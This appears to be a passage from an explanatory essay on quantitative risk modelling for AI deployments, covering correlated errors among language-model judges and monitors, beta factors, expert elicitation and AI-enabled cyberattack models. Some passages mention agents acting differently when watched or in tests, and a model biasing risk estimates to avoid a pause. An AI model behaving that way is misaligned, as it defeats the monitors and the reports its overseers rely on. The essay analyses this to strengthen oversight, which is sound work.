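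They also never claimed that redundancy is useless. A vote among three of their programs failed on about 0.004% of inputs on average, compared with 0.07% for a single program, which is nearly a twentyfold improvement. But if failures were independent, the programs' individual failure counts would imply an improvement of over 600-fold, so an analyst who assumed independence would have greatly overestimated the benefit of voting.

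### A repeat with coding agents

AI coding agents have made extra versions easy to produce, which has revived interest in the method. In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (2026), Ron, Baudry and Monperrus repeated the experiment with agents from five vendors. According to Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming* (2026), a blog post that compares the two experiments, the agents wrote 69 programs to the 1986 specification, 23 in each of three languages. Of these, 21 failed the acceptance test, and the agents got no chance to repair them.

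| Programs | Expected joint failures if independent | Actual joint failures | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Students, Pascal (1986) | 127 | 1,255 | 10 |
| Agents, Pascal | 6 | 426 | 71 |
| Agents, Python | 57 | 424 | 7 |
| Agents, Rust | 6 | 424 | 71 |

The agents' programs failed together less often than the students' did, but in Pascal and Rust their failures were much further from independent. The totals for the three languages are almost identical, which suggests that a few hundred inputs were hard for the agents whatever language they used. It isn't clear why, but all the agents worked from one specification, and this forty-year-old problem may have been in their training data.

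A company that has agents write two versions of its sandbox should therefore not assume that the versions will fail independently just because their code looks different. *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (2026) proposes measuring how much the code differs separately from whether the versions fail on the same inputs.

### Language models that make the same mistakes

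AI companies often use one language model to check another, for example as an activity monitor or as a judge of test results. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, measured how often models choose the same wrong answer to a multiple-choice question. In one dataset, with 71 models and about 14,000 questions, two models that were both wrong gave the same answer 60% of the time. Picking among the three wrong answers at random would give 33%. In another dataset, with 349 models, the rate was 42%, compared with 13% for random picking.

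Random picking is a weak baseline, because some wrong answers are more tempting than others and people would probably also converge on those. It is more worrying that accurate models agreed on their wrong answers more than inaccurate models did, even when they came from different companies and had different architectures.

Shared errors can make one model a worse check on another. When Kim and colleagues used a model to judge other models' answers, it overrated models less accurate than itself, because it marked a wrong answer as correct whenever it would have made the same error. The effect was often larger for models from the judge's own company. So an activity monitor that catches 95% of the harmful actions testers invent might catch a smaller share of those that an agent built on a related model would take. The company deploying the agent should test the monitor on the agent's own mistakes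 if it can collect enough of them.

Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, measured how much a panel of judges is worth. Nine models from seven families had to say whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it, or does neither. The correct answer was whatever most of 100 human annotators had chosen. The average correlation ρ between the models' errors was 0.39. A standard formula converts this into an equivalent number of independent judges:

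k / (1 + (k − 1)ρ) = 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.39) ≈ 2.2

Adding more judges with the same correlation could not raise the figure above about 2.6. All nine models were wrong on 51 of the 1,000 items, but fewer than one such item would be expected if their errors were independent. When all nine agreed, they were right 91% of the time. The whole panel scored 72.0%, compared with 71.8% for the best single model.

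The human annotators may have disagreed with each other on some of the 51 items, in which case "wrong" only means siding with the minority. Kohli tried to account for this by grouping the items by how much the annotators disagreed, but this explained only a small part of the panel's shortfall. A task about choosing the better of two answers gave a similar equivalent number, 2.0.

Most of those models are now old. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 on 400 pairs of answers in which one answer was known to be better. The three models were right 91 to 93% of the time, but the correlation between their errors was 0.56, and they made the same error 7.7 times as often as they would have if their errors were independent. Because the models made so few errors, the correlation could be anywhere from 0.42 to 0.68. Even the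 low end of that range is above the correlation of 0.20 for five smaller models with publicly available weights.

Using models from different companies did not make errors less correlated. Across the six leading models that Hossain and colleagues tested, the correlation was 0.42 between companies and 0.40 among three Gemini models. The correlation between a leading model and a small one was only 0.07. The researchers could not identify why the correlation was higher among leading models. When they trained three small models on preference data, a common step in making leading models, the correlation between them fell slightly.

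### What a second monitor adds

A company can use these correlations to estimate roughly how much a second activity monitor would help. If each monitor misses a fraction p of harmful actions and their errors have correlation ρ, both miss an action with probability p² + ρp(1 − p). Suppose the first monitor misses 5% of harmful actions and either monitor can raise the alarm.

| Second monitor | Correlation with the first | Actions missed by both |
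|---|---|---|
| Misses 5%, independent | 0 | 0.25% |
| Misses 5%, another leading model | 0.56 | 2.9% |
| Misses 20%, a small model | 0.07 | 1.6% |

(The last row uses the general formula for unequal error rates.) Adding a second leading model removes less than half of the misses, but it would remove 95% if the two models' errors were independent. A small model that misses four times as many actions would work better as the second model, because it makes different mistakes.

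This advice could fail in practice because a weaker monitor may raise more false alarms, which take up the response team's time. Weaker models can also make decisions less accurate when an alarm requires a majority vote rather than a flag from either model. In Hossain and colleagues' experiments, a majority vote of the top three models was right 93.3% of the time, compared with 91.5% for a mixed panel of eleven.

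The models in these studies compared short texts with known answers. An activity monitor has to follow a long series of actions, most of them harmless, by an agent that might behave differently if it knows about the monitor. The correlation could be higher or lower in that setting. The studies are good evidence against assuming zero correlation in a risk model, but they don't establish what value to use instead.

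### The beta factor

Analysts need some way to put shared failures into a fault tree, and the most common is the *beta factor*. They assume that a fraction β of a component's failures also disables every other component of the same kind, and that the rest are independent. If two identical components each fail with probability Q, both fail with probability:

βQ + ((1 − β)Q)²

If two monitors each miss 5% of actions and the beta factor is 0.1, the probability that both miss an action is 0.005 + 0.002 = 0.007, nearly three times the 0.0025 expected without shared failures. The first term, which represents shared failures, soon makes up most of the total as components become more reliable or more numerous.

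Zhang, Bao and colleagues (2021), in *An Integrated Risk Assessment Process of Safety-Related Digital I&C Systems*, applied the method to the software of a reactor's automatic shutdown system. The system has four redundant divisions, each with processors that compare sensor readings with safety limits. The researchers estimated that a processor's software fails on its own with a probability of about 1.6 in 10,000, and that the processors in all four divisions fail together with a probability of about 8.5 in a million. Four independent failures would coincide with a probability of about 6 in 10 million billion, so the estimate for all four divisions comes almost entirely from the shared-failure term, βQ. Doubling either the beta factor or the total failure probability of a single processor would double that estimate, so both values should be well supported by evidence.

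Analysts can estimate beta factors for pumps and valves from failure records, but digital equipment has few such records. Rolland and Schneider (2022), in *Lessons Learned in PRA Modeling of Digital Instrumentation and Control Systems*, so took beta factors for digital hardware from an international safety standard. They found the results too pessimistic for highly redundant equipment, because the method assumes that a shared cause disables every component. They preferred a "shock" model, in which a shared event may disable only some components.

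The beta factor suits software less well than hardware. Two identical pumps can wear differently, and silt may clog one before the other, but two copies of a program have exactly the same bugs. If both copies receive the same input in the same state and one fails, the other will too. Their beta factor for design faults is therefore close to 1, whatever the figure for the computers they run on.

If the programs differ, the beta factor depends on the inputs. In the earlier example, where half of all programs fail on 1% of inputs, a second program fails on half of the inputs that make the first fail, so the beta factor is about 0.5. If instead 5% of inputs each made a tenth of programs fail, a single program would still fail on 0.5% of inputs, but the beta factor would be about 0.1. Testing one program could not distinguish these cases, and a change in how people use the system could turn one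 into the other. For this reason, Eckhardt and Lee doubted that a single number could represent shared failure in software.

In one experiment, when a student's program failed, another chosen at random failed on the same input about 2% of the time. In another, when one of three leading language models made an error, another made the same error about 60% of the time. Using these rates as beta factors for the company's two monitors gives a joint miss rate of 0.34% with the first and 3% with the second. An analyst could defend either result by citing a published experiment.

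### When several teams analyse the same system

That ninefold gap arises even though both analysts agree on how often one monitor fails. In the 1980s, the European Commission's research centre at Ispra in Italy ran benchmark exercises to test how much such choices affect real assessments. Teams from several countries separately analysed the same reactor safety system. Their estimates of its failure probability differed widely at first, partly because they drew different fault trees and chose different failure data. The estimates became much closer once the teams adopted a common fault tree and common data.

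The main problem was thus the teams' disagreement over what belonged in the model and which records applied to it, not the arithmetic. Two teams modelling an AI deployment would probably disagree on the same points. In the AI company's example, a team that thought of the bad settings file would calculate a baseline risk more than twice as high as a team that didn't.

A later Ispra exercise covered *human reliability analysis*, which estimates how likely people are to make a mistake in a given task. Disagreement between teams was harder to remove in this exercise. Teams that used the same method on the same task still reached very different probabilities, because they had to use their own judgment on matters such as how stressful the task was and whether a colleague would notice an error.

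Those exercises could only compare the teams with each other. An international study led from the Halden reactor project in Norway had teams of analysts predict how real control-room crews would perform in simulated accidents, then compared the predictions with the crews' actual performance, which the analysts had not seen. In a later US study, several teams used each method, so the researchers could separate the effect of the method from that of the team. Both studies found considerable differences between teams using the same method. Teams did better when they had studied in detail what the crews would have to do and what might confuse them, which is a good argument for doing that work before choosing any numbers.

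However, simulator studies can't verify small failure probabilities. If a dozen crews all complete a task, the true chance of failure could still be as high as 22% at 95% confidence. The studies are more useful for showing which tasks are harder than others.

Human reliability analysis matters to an AI company because one of its safeguards, the response team, consists of people. It can also affect estimates of software failure. Zhang and colleagues had little test data, so they traced software failures back to developers' mistakes and estimated those mistakes with human reliability methods. If analysts disagreed about how often developers make mistakes, they would also disagree about the program's failure probability.

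Giving every team the same data also makes their answers agree whether or not the data are right. Analysts who trained on the same handbooks may overlook the same failures, just as the students made the same mistake about straight lines. An AI company that wants a second opinion on its risk model should therefore ask the new team to draw its own fault tree before seeing the first one. The most useful result may be a cut set that only one team found.

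## Expert estimates where there is no failure record

An AI company may have to decide about a safeguard that has no operating history and few test results. The company's risk model still needs a failure probability for the safeguard, so someone has to estimate it by judgement. Nuclear analysts have used expert judgement to estimate how reliable a reactor's safety software is from how carefully it was developed. AI researchers have used expert judgement to estimate how much damage attackers could do with a more capable AI model.

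### From the quality of development to a failure probability

*Developing a Bayesian Belief Network Model* (Chu, Varuttamaseni and colleagues, 2018; NRC report NUREG/CR-7233) uses a Bayesian network, also called a Bayesian belief network, to estimate a program's probability of failure on demand. The model divides software development into five phases: requirements, design, implementation, testing, and installation. Experts judge how well the developers worked in each phase and how well other people checked that work. The model combines these judgements with the program's size and complexity to estimate how many defects the developers introduced and how many the checkers removed. It then calculates the probability of failure from the number of defects left.

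The table applies a simplified version to the AI company's new sandbox, with invented numbers.

| Phase | Defects from earlier phases | New defects | Share removed | Defects left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Requirements | 0 | 10 | 70% | 3 |
| Design | 3 | 10 | 70% | 3.9 |
| Implementation | 3.9 | 20 | 80% | 4.8 |
| Testing | 4.8 | 0 | 80% | 0.96 |
| Installation | 0.96 | 0 | 50% | 0.48 |

If a typical remaining defect makes the sandbox fail on one attempt in 5,000, the probability of failure on demand is 0.48 / 5,000, or about 1 in 10,000.

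This result depends heavily on the experts' judgements. If testing removes 60% of defects instead of 80%, twice as many remain and the failure probability doubles. If a typical defect causes a failure on one attempt in 500, the probability rises tenfold. An expert can reasonably estimate from the test plan how many defects it would catch, but estimating how often an undiscovered defect would cause a failure is much harder.

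Chu and colleagues needed three rounds of expert elicitation. In the first two, specialists in software quality helped design the network and fill in its tables, which the researchers then updated with published data and limited development data. In the third, people who knew two trial systems judged how well each system's developers had done their work. One system controls part of a test reactor in Idaho, and the other is a prototype protection system for Korean reactors.

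*Application of a bayesian belief network model to reliability assessment* describes the Korean trial, where the experts worked from a checklist that the system's own verification team had derived. The trial showed that analysts could complete the network and get a probability from it. They were using the method because they had no record of failures over many demands, which they would have needed to show that the probability was accurate.

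### Estimating developers' mistakes

Shorthill, Bao and colleagues (2021), in *A Bayesian and HRA-Aided Method for the Novel Reliability Analysis of Software*, try to reduce the need for expert elicitation. Like Zhang and colleagues, they trace software failures to developers' mistakes and use human reliability analysis to estimate those. Their method, BAHAMAS, has four steps:

1. Estimate how often existing safety software of a similar kind fails on demand.
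2. Estimate the probability that such software contains faults, from how often people make mistakes in writing requirements and code.
3. Divide the first figure by the second. The result is the "fault parameter".
4. Estimate the probability of faults in the new program and multiply it by the fault parameter.

For generic safety software, the estimated failure probability is 0.000204, and the estimated probability of a mistake is 0.000304 for requirements and 0.00228 for writing the software. If a program involved one task of each kind, the probability of faults would be about 0.0026 and the fault parameter about 0.08. A team twice as likely to make mistakes would then produce software with a failure probability of about 0.0004.

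Few programmers would believe that a program has only a 0.26% chance of containing a fault. An estimate that is too low need not distort the result, because only the ratio between the estimates for the new program and the generic one affects it. If the analysts underestimate both by the same factor, the errors cancel.

But in their case study, a reactor's automatic shutdown system, Shorthill and colleagues had no information about how its developers worked, so they assumed the same quality of development as for generic software. Unless the two networks differ in structure, this assumption makes the ratio 1, so the result is the generic failure probability and the human-error estimates don't affect it.

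The generic figure has a similar weakness. Shorthill and colleagues based their prior on the strictest level of the international safety standard IEC 61508, which corresponds to a failure probability below 1 in 10,000. They chose a lognormal distribution that peaks at that value, but its long upper tail raises the mean to 0.0129, over 100 times higher. Under this distribution, the software has only a 4% chance of meeting the standard's limit.

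They then updated the prior with 4,457 failure-free demands on safety systems, taken from Chu and colleagues' report. This reduced the mean by a factor of about 60, to 0.000204. A uniform prior, which uses nothing from the standard, would have given 0.00022 from the same data. So the estimate depends almost entirely on the record of demands rather than on what the standard implies about good development.

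In *A novel approach for software reliability analysis* (2021), Shorthill and colleagues report that the results of their case study of the method agree with published values. This agreement is good evidence only if the published values came from counting failures. If they were also expert estimates, the two sets could agree because they rest on the same assumptions.

### Whether good practice predicts low failure rates

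IEC 61508 defines four *safety integrity levels*. For a safeguard that acts only occasionally, level 1 means a probability of failure on demand between 1 in 100 and 1 in 10. Each further level is ten times stricter, so level 4 means between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in 10,000. Developers usually justify a level for software by following the practices the standard prescribes for that level, without measuring how often the software fails. An analyst who treats the level as a failure probability therefore assumes that following the practices makes failures that rare.

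Bäckström, Holmberg and colleagues (2014), in *Quantification of reactor protection system software reliability*, make that assumption explicit. They estimate a program's reliability from its safety integrity level, its complexity, and any available tests and operating experience. They expect complex software to fail more often than simple software that has had the same checks, but note that there is no generally accepted way to measure complexity.

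They also had an operating record for TELEPERM XS, a digital control platform used at more than 60 nuclear-related plants. In over thirteen years, the platform had no common-cause failures. Corrupted messages between computers caused two individual failures in 3.4 million hours. This record is useful evidence about the platform's operating system, which runs all the time.

The record couldn't provide a failure probability for the application software, which decides when to start a safety function. A fault there would appear only when a plant needed the function, and that had not happened. An AI company's activity monitor could likewise run for a year without crashing and never encounter a harmful action. The company would know that the monitor stays on, but not whether it can detect a harmful action.

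Careful development very probably reduces failures, because a defect removed in review can't cause a failure later. But a rating such as "level 3" may not predict the failure rate to within a factor of ten. Researchers could test whether it does by rating many programs before release and comparing the ratings with how often each program later failed. Bäckström et al. and Shorthill et al. both assume a relationship between ratings and failure rates without testing it.

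In Knight and Leveson's experiment, programs that had met the same requirements differed widely in how often they failed, which gives some reason to doubt failure probabilities based on judgements of development quality. Programs written by professional developers under strict rules would probably vary less. Still, an AI company should use those judgements to decide which safeguard to test first, and base its estimate of the failure probability on tests where it can.

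### How to ask experts for a probability

The company could ask its security engineers, "If this version of the agent attempts 1,000 unauthorised connections under the current settings, how many will reach an outside computer?" Everyone would then be estimating the same quantity, and the company could later check the answer. If it instead asked, "How likely is the sandbox to fail?", one engineer might think of a crash and another of an agent escaping within the next year.

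Many engineers know their system well but have little practice in expressing uncertainty as a number. In *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025) give experts guidance on forecasting, simple calibration exercises, and background such as past incidents and base rates. The experts then follow the IDEA protocol ("investigate, discuss, estimate, aggregate"). They make separate estimates, discuss their reasons as a group, and revise their estimates separately, and then the organisers combine the results. If the group talked first, a confident or senior member could pull everyone towards one figure.

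For each quantity, the experts give the lowest and highest plausible values and a best guess. They also state how confident they are that the true value lies between the two limits. Letting them choose this confidence level, instead of asking everyone for a 90% interval, is meant to reduce overconfidence.

Organisers can check for overconfidence with *calibration questions*, whose answers they know but the experts don't. Suppose an engineer gives 90% intervals for the results of ten past security tests. About nine should contain the true result. If only five do, the engineer is almost certainly overconfident, because a well-calibrated person would get five or fewer right only about once in 600 attempts.

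The organisers can then give more weight to the experts who did well. In the best-known scheme, which the mathematician Roger Cooke developed, an expert's weight depends on their calibration and on how narrow their intervals are. If only calibration counted, an expert could score well by giving uselessly wide intervals.

The weights given to experts can change a decision. Suppose the activity monitor is down, the agent makes two harmful attempts a month, and two experts put the sandbox's failure probability at 0.005 and 0.07. With equal weights, the combined probability is 0.0375 and the expected rate is 0.075 harmful events a month. This is above the company's break-even rate of 0.05, so the company would pause. If the first expert did much better on the calibration questions and gets 80% of the weight, the probability falls to 0.018 and the rate to 0.036, so the company would continue.

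Cooke and other researchers have compared performance weights with equal weights across several dozen past elicitations. Performance weights have usually been more accurate, but their advantage shrinks on questions that were not used to set the weights, and critics dispute how much of it would remain with a new panel.

Performance weighting is most justified when the calibration questions resemble the real one. An AI company could use old test results to find out which engineers best predict how often a sandbox fails, but it has no comparable questions for judging who is good at predicting an unprecedented catastrophe. Murray and colleagues give all their experts equal weight, which seems reasonable for questions about AI systems that don't exist yet.

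### A model of AI-enabled cyberattacks

Murray and colleagues, who mostly work at the non-profit SaferAI, use expert estimates in a six-step method for modelling the risks of AI:

1. Choose a set of representative scenarios.
2. Break each scenario down into quantities that experts can estimate.
3. Estimate the risk without AI.
4. Choose indicators of AI capability, such as scores on benchmarks (standard sets of test tasks).
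5. Ask experts how each quantity would change at different levels of capability.
6. Combine the estimates by simulation.

Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, apply the method to nine kinds of cyberattack, from phishing by amateurs to espionage by states. The expected annual damage from each kind is the product of four factors:

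attackers × attempts per attacker per year × probability of success × damage per successful attack

One scenario covers ransomware attacks on small businesses, in which criminals lock or steal a company's data and demand payment. The estimate starts from scores on Cybench, a benchmark of 40 hacking puzzles, and BountyBench, a benchmark of 40 real software vulnerabilities. When the researchers ran their simulations in October 2025, the best scores were 55% on Cybench and 12.5% on BountyBench. They ranked the tasks by difficulty and used each score to identify the hardest task that an AI model could probably solve.

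They then asked experts to imagine that criminals had full access to an AI model that could solve everything up to that task, and to estimate each factor. For the probability of success, the experts estimated the probability of each step, such as gaining access to the network and encrypting the data. The attack works only if every step does, so the model multiplies these probabilities.

As an invented example, suppose that without AI, 100 groups each make 20 attempts a year, 5% of attempts succeed, and each success does $1 million of damage. The expected damage is $100 million a year. Now suppose that AI increases the number of groups and the attempts per group by 20% each, the damage per successful attack by 10%, and the probability of success from 5% to 7%. The expected damage more than doubles, to about $222 million a year, although no single factor grew by more than 40%. The rise in the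 probability of success could itself come from small changes. If an attack has five steps, all of which must succeed, increasing the probability of each from 55% to 59% is enough.

Murray and colleagues represent uncertainty by turning each expert's limits and best guess into a probability distribution. In each run of the simulation, they pick one expert at random and draw values for all the factors from that expert's distributions. If an expert expects AI to help with every part of an attack, the simulation therefore doesn't combine that person's estimate for one factor with a sceptic's estimate for another.

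### How the cyber experts behaved

The researchers invited 43 cybersecurity experts, and nine agreed to take part. The nine worked only on the scenario for small businesses, which required 50 sets of estimates from each person, one for each of ten factors at five levels of capability. Murray and colleagues say a single risk model can take up to a month of part-time work.

The experts disagreed much more about quantities, such as the number of attackers, than about probabilities, partly because a probability can't exceed 1 but the number of attackers has no obvious limit. Their disagreement about quantities also grew as the benchmark tasks became harder. A company that wanted to narrow the range of expected damage would therefore probably learn more from better data on how many criminals are active than from another estimate of the chance that one step succeeds.

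An expert whose estimate is far from the others' has reason to be less certain of it. Murray and colleagues tested whether such experts gave wider intervals and found correlations between 0.08 and 0.8, with a mean of 0.38, so some experts took little account of how unusual their views were. One expert apparently overlooked the baseline and gave a figure three times lower. Another gave identical estimates for every level of capability.

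A small test of the baseline figures was more encouraging. Before sending twelve probabilities to an expert reviewer, the researchers falsified three of them, along with the reasons given for those three. The reviewer objected to all three. But the test used only one reviewer, and it is easier to object to a false figure than to supply the correct one.

The researchers don't currently recommend using their exact figures for decisions. They consider the models more useful for comparisons, such as finding the step of an attack where AI helps most. In the models, AI appeared to help particularly with gaining initial access, running malicious code, and the final damaging action, though this varied a good deal between scenarios.

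The mapping will also need to be replaced regularly. Once AI models solve the hardest benchmark task, further gains in ability don't change the estimated risk until someone chooses a harder benchmark and repeats the elicitation.

### Thresholds and bands

Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats*, want to turn such estimates into risk thresholds. Companies' existing cyber thresholds mostly describe what an AI model can do, not how likely that is to cause harm. Jackson and colleagues propose a Bayesian network that combines test results, information about attackers, and the state of defences. They illustrate it with phishing, where AI affects how convincing and personalised the messages are and how many attackers can send, but also helps defenders detect them. They don't propose a particular threshold, but crossing one could trigger a pause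 or an audit.

A simplified example shows how new evidence could do this. Suppose a company will pause if there is more than a 10% chance that its AI model can run a phishing campaign unaided. Experts initially put the chance at 5%. The company then runs a test that detects the ability 80% of the time when it is present and gives a false alarm 10% of the time when it isn't. If the test is positive, the probability becomes:

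(0.05 × 0.8) / (0.05 × 0.8 + 0.95 × 0.1) ≈ 0.30

The company should pause. If the experts had started at 1%, the same test result would have raised the estimate to only 7%, and the company would have continued. A network makes it easy to see how the starting estimate affects the result, but it can't determine which starting estimate is right.

A standard Bayesian network also doesn't allow feedback loops. For example, better defences may make attackers change their methods, and the new methods may lead to better defences. To model this, analysts would have to extend the network or build a separate copy for each period.

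Murray and colleagues describe a banded approach by Wisakanto and colleagues in which assessors multiply the probabilities that a dangerous capability exists, that somebody misuses it, and that the misuse causes harm. The assessors then use a ten-level matrix that combines likelihood with severity.

Probability ranges widen when assessors multiply them. For example, if a capability certainly exists, the chance of misuse is between 1 in 100 and 1 in 10, and the chance of resulting harm is between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100, then the overall probability is between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in 1,000. Each uncertain input spans a factor of 10, but the result spans a factor of 100, and a pause threshold of 1 in 10,000 would lie in the middle of that range on a logarithmic scale.

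### Harm in society and the safeguards of one deployment

The cyber models estimate damage across the whole economy if attackers have unrestricted use of an AI model. A company deciding whether to pause needs to know how much of that damage its own deployment would cause, given the safeguards working today. Murray and colleagues leave safeguards out because determined attackers can currently bypass most of them. They suggest analysts could add a factor for the probability that an attacker gains unrestricted access.

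The access factor could connect the two kinds of model. A risk monitor could supply it from the current status of the safeguards, while the model of society would supply the damage. In the ransomware example, AI adds about $122 million of damage a year, or $10 million a month. If a company's safeguards reduce the probability of unrestricted access to 5%, the expected extra damage is $0.5 million a month, far below the $5 million a month that a pause would cost. If the safeguards fail completely, the extra damage rises to $10 million a month and the company should pause.

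The comparison also depends on what attackers would do during the pause. If they could get 60% of the same help from another developer's model, pausing would prevent only $4 million of damage a month, which is less than the pause would cost. A risk model limited to one deployment's safeguards leaves out this alternative source of help. Including it requires a model of society, which can't be used to check whether the deployment's sandbox is currently open.

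The two kinds of model also differ in how much guesswork they need. The company can test its access limits and count how often they fail, but it has to guess how many criminal groups would take up ransomware if a better AI model were available, because it can't experiment on them. For some harms, such as an agent deleting a customer's files, the company can leave criminals out of the model and work mostly from its own tests and records.

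### Dependence, coverage and validation

*Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling*, by Jackson and colleagues, describes a workshop where 22 experts identified several weaknesses in models of societal harm. One is that most of these risk models treat their parameters as independent. But AI capabilities tend to improve together, so an AI model that is good at writing malware is probably also good at avoiding detection.

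Suppose an attack has five steps, each with a 50% chance of success. The attack succeeds about 3% of the time if the steps are independent, but 50% of the time if one underlying ability decides all five. Murray and colleagues try to account for this dependence by asking experts to assume that the previous step has succeeded. That is the right question, but experts have to work out the effect in their heads. The model also omits some links between factors, such as the likelihood that easier attacks would attract more criminals.

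Modelling the link between every pair of parameters soon becomes impractical. Five parameters have 10 pairs, and ten have 45. Experts would have to estimate the strength of each link, often with less evidence than they had for the parameters themselves. The workshop's participants saw this as a good reason to keep models small.

Nine scenarios also can't cover every way of misusing AI for cyberattacks, so participants thought that the totals from many current models may be best understood as lower bounds on the risk. A total above the company's threshold can therefore justify a pause, but a total below it can't rule one out, because the missing scenarios could make up the difference. This reasoning only works if the estimates for the modelled scenarios aren't too high, and an overconfident or alarmed group of experts could easily overestimate them.

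The most serious problem is that nobody can check the totals. Insurers can compare a flood model with decades of floods, but the catastrophes in these models haven't happened. Even for ordinary cybercrime, which is common, sources disagree widely about the damage, and reports rarely record whether the attackers used AI.

Researchers can check parts of a risk model instead. Jackson and colleagues suggest comparing its estimates with the results of *uplift studies*, experiments that measure how much better people do at a task with AI help. If experts predicted that AI would double novices' success at one step and an experiment found no effect, the researchers should correct that estimate and become more sceptical of the others.

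Analysts can also vary the inputs to see which ones change the conclusion. If the ranking of two safeguards stays the same under every plausible input, the company can rely on that ranking more. But this only tests the model against inputs that its builders thought plausible.

Participants favoured updating a risk model when the evidence changes, such as after the release of a much more capable AI model, rather than only on a fixed schedule. This requires someone to record the assumptions behind each parameter. A risk monitor needs a list of components and their status. An AI company could keep a similar list of assumptions and recalculate the risk when one turns out to be false.

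### Estimates by language models

Murray and colleagues got estimates from human experts for only one of their nine scenarios. For the other eight, they instructed Claude Sonnet 4.5, an AI model from Anthropic, to answer as five different cybersecurity specialists. One human expert then checked all of the model's estimates for implausible values.

On the scenario that both groups assessed, the AI model's probabilities were within 6% of the human experts' on average and never differed by more than 15%, but its estimates of quantities were up to 70% lower. The close agreement on probabilities gives little assurance about the total increase in risk, which could differ by more than a factor of ten because the risk model multiplies the factors together.

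In earlier tests that Murray and colleagues summarise, the AI model's estimates followed the difficulty of hacking tasks and changed sensibly when the researchers described stronger attackers or defenders. They also closely matched those of one of two groups of human experts. These results suggest the estimates are coherent but don't establish that they are accurate, particularly as the two human groups' estimates differed.

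Some of the results from the eight scenarios look like artefacts. In two of the nine models, AI available in 2025 reduced the expected damage. The researchers suggest two reasons. The AI model's output included the argument that AI tools could mislead skilled attackers or slow them down, which is possible. Its ranges also tended to be narrower and more symmetrical than the baseline ranges, which lowers the mean even if the best guess rises.

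This can happen because the researchers calculate the mean of a quantity as (lowest + 4 × best guess + highest) / 6. Suppose the baseline damage per attack ranges from $1 million to $30 million, with a best guess of $2 million. The mean is $6.5 million. If an estimator raises the best guess to $2.5 million but lowers the maximum to $5 million, the mean falls by more than half, to $2.7 million, even though the estimator thinks a typical attack will do more damage.

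The AI model also sometimes predicted less risk when attackers had a more capable system, even though it was told that the more capable system could do everything the weaker one could. The human experts' combined estimates rose steadily with capability. The experts may have been more consistent because they saw all the tasks together.

Five personas are also unlikely to give five independent opinions. If their errors have a correlation of 0.8, they are worth about 1.2 independent estimators under the formula for a panel of judges. The personas disagreed less than the human experts did, which could reflect either better judgement or a shared source of error.

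Jackson and colleagues also object that measuring the risks of AI with AI is circular. A language model that underestimates what systems like it can do would also underestimate the danger. A more capable one might recognise that its answer will affect whether a company pauses a system, and give a biased estimate. There is no evidence that this happened in the cyber study, but a company would find it hard to rule out, because it would be using the model where it had no outcomes to check the estimates against.

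The objection is strongest when a developer asks an AI model about the risk of deploying that model or a closely related one. It is much weaker for tasks whose answers engineers can check, such as listing ways a sandbox could fail. For probabilities, a sensible compromise would be to give the AI model calibration questions about past tests and use its estimates only for similar questions.

### The objection that the numbers are guesses

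In *AI Existential Risk Probabilities Are Too Unreliable to Inform Policy* (2024), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that estimates of the chance that AI will cause human extinction are guesses in numerical form, because there are no past cases to count and no tested theory from which to calculate the probability. They add that no one can show that a forecaster is good at predicting such events, since a good record on elections or economic growth may not carry over.

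Narayanan and Kapoor criticise forecasts of extinction, and their criticism doesn't apply equally to every number in a risk model. A company can check an engineer's estimate about its sandbox by running thousands of tests. Tests are a less reliable check on the estimated rate at which an agent attempts harmful actions, since the agent may behave differently in tests. When estimating the probability that a deployment leads to a global catastrophe, the company is in much the same position as those forecasters, and breaking the catastrophe down into steps helps only if there is evidence about the steps.

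Supporters of risk modelling reply that rough numbers can still be useful. Murray and colleagues argue that publishing an estimate for each step lets experts see exactly where they disagree, which is difficult if one group calls a risk "significant" and another calls it "moderate". Jackson and colleagues add that the same safeguard can matter most in two models even when their totals are very different.

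How much this reply helps with a pause decision depends on which numbers are uncertain. Suppose the AI company has good test data on its safeguards but can only guess that its agent attempts something harmful between 0.2 and 20 times a month. In the earlier example, each attempt has a 0.145 chance of causing harm when the sandbox has failed and a 0.012 chance when the activity monitor is down for maintenance. If the attempt rate is the same in both cases, losing the sandbox is about twelve times worse, whatever that rate is. The agent might make more attempts while unwatched, but it would have to make about twelve times as many to reverse the ranking, so the company can safely decide to repair the sandbox first.

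Deciding whether to pause requires an estimate of the attempt rate itself. With a break-even rate of 0.05 harmful events a month, the company should pause for a failed sandbox if the agent makes more than about 0.34 attempts a month, and for a monitor outage if it makes more than about 4.2. Most of the experts' range lies above 0.34, so their guess is good enough to support a pause when the sandbox fails. It doesn't settle the decision when the monitor is down, because 4.2 falls well inside the range.

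The company could ask its experts whether they think the true rate is above or below these break-even figures. An engineer may not know whether the agent makes one harmful attempt a month or ten, but still be confident that it makes more than one every three months. That answer would justify a pause for a failed sandbox. The company could record the engineer's reasons and revisit the decision if they turned out to be wrong.

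## Failures that the models left out

Experts can only estimate the probability of failures that somebody has thought of. Suppose the AI company lets its agent send email, and the agent attaches a customer's confidential file to a message. The sandbox blocks connections to unknown computers but allows the approved mail server, so the file gets out even though every safeguard works as designed. The company's risk model has no cut set for this event, so the event's probability in the model is zero.

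*Completeness uncertainty* is uncertainty about the failure modes that a model does not contain. Analysts can express doubt about a listed failure by widening its probability distribution, but this does not account for failures missing from the list. According to the NRC's FAQ on PRA, analysts may have left a scenario out because they thought it unimportant, or nobody may have known about it.

Reactor models have had large gaps of both kinds. The Reactor Safety Study gave only a cursory analysis of a 1975 fire at the Browns Ferry plant, and detailed fire models came later. Analysts mostly modelled reactors at full power until 1990, when a French study showed that core damage could be about as frequent at low power or during a shutdown.

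### The Space Shuttle before and after Challenger

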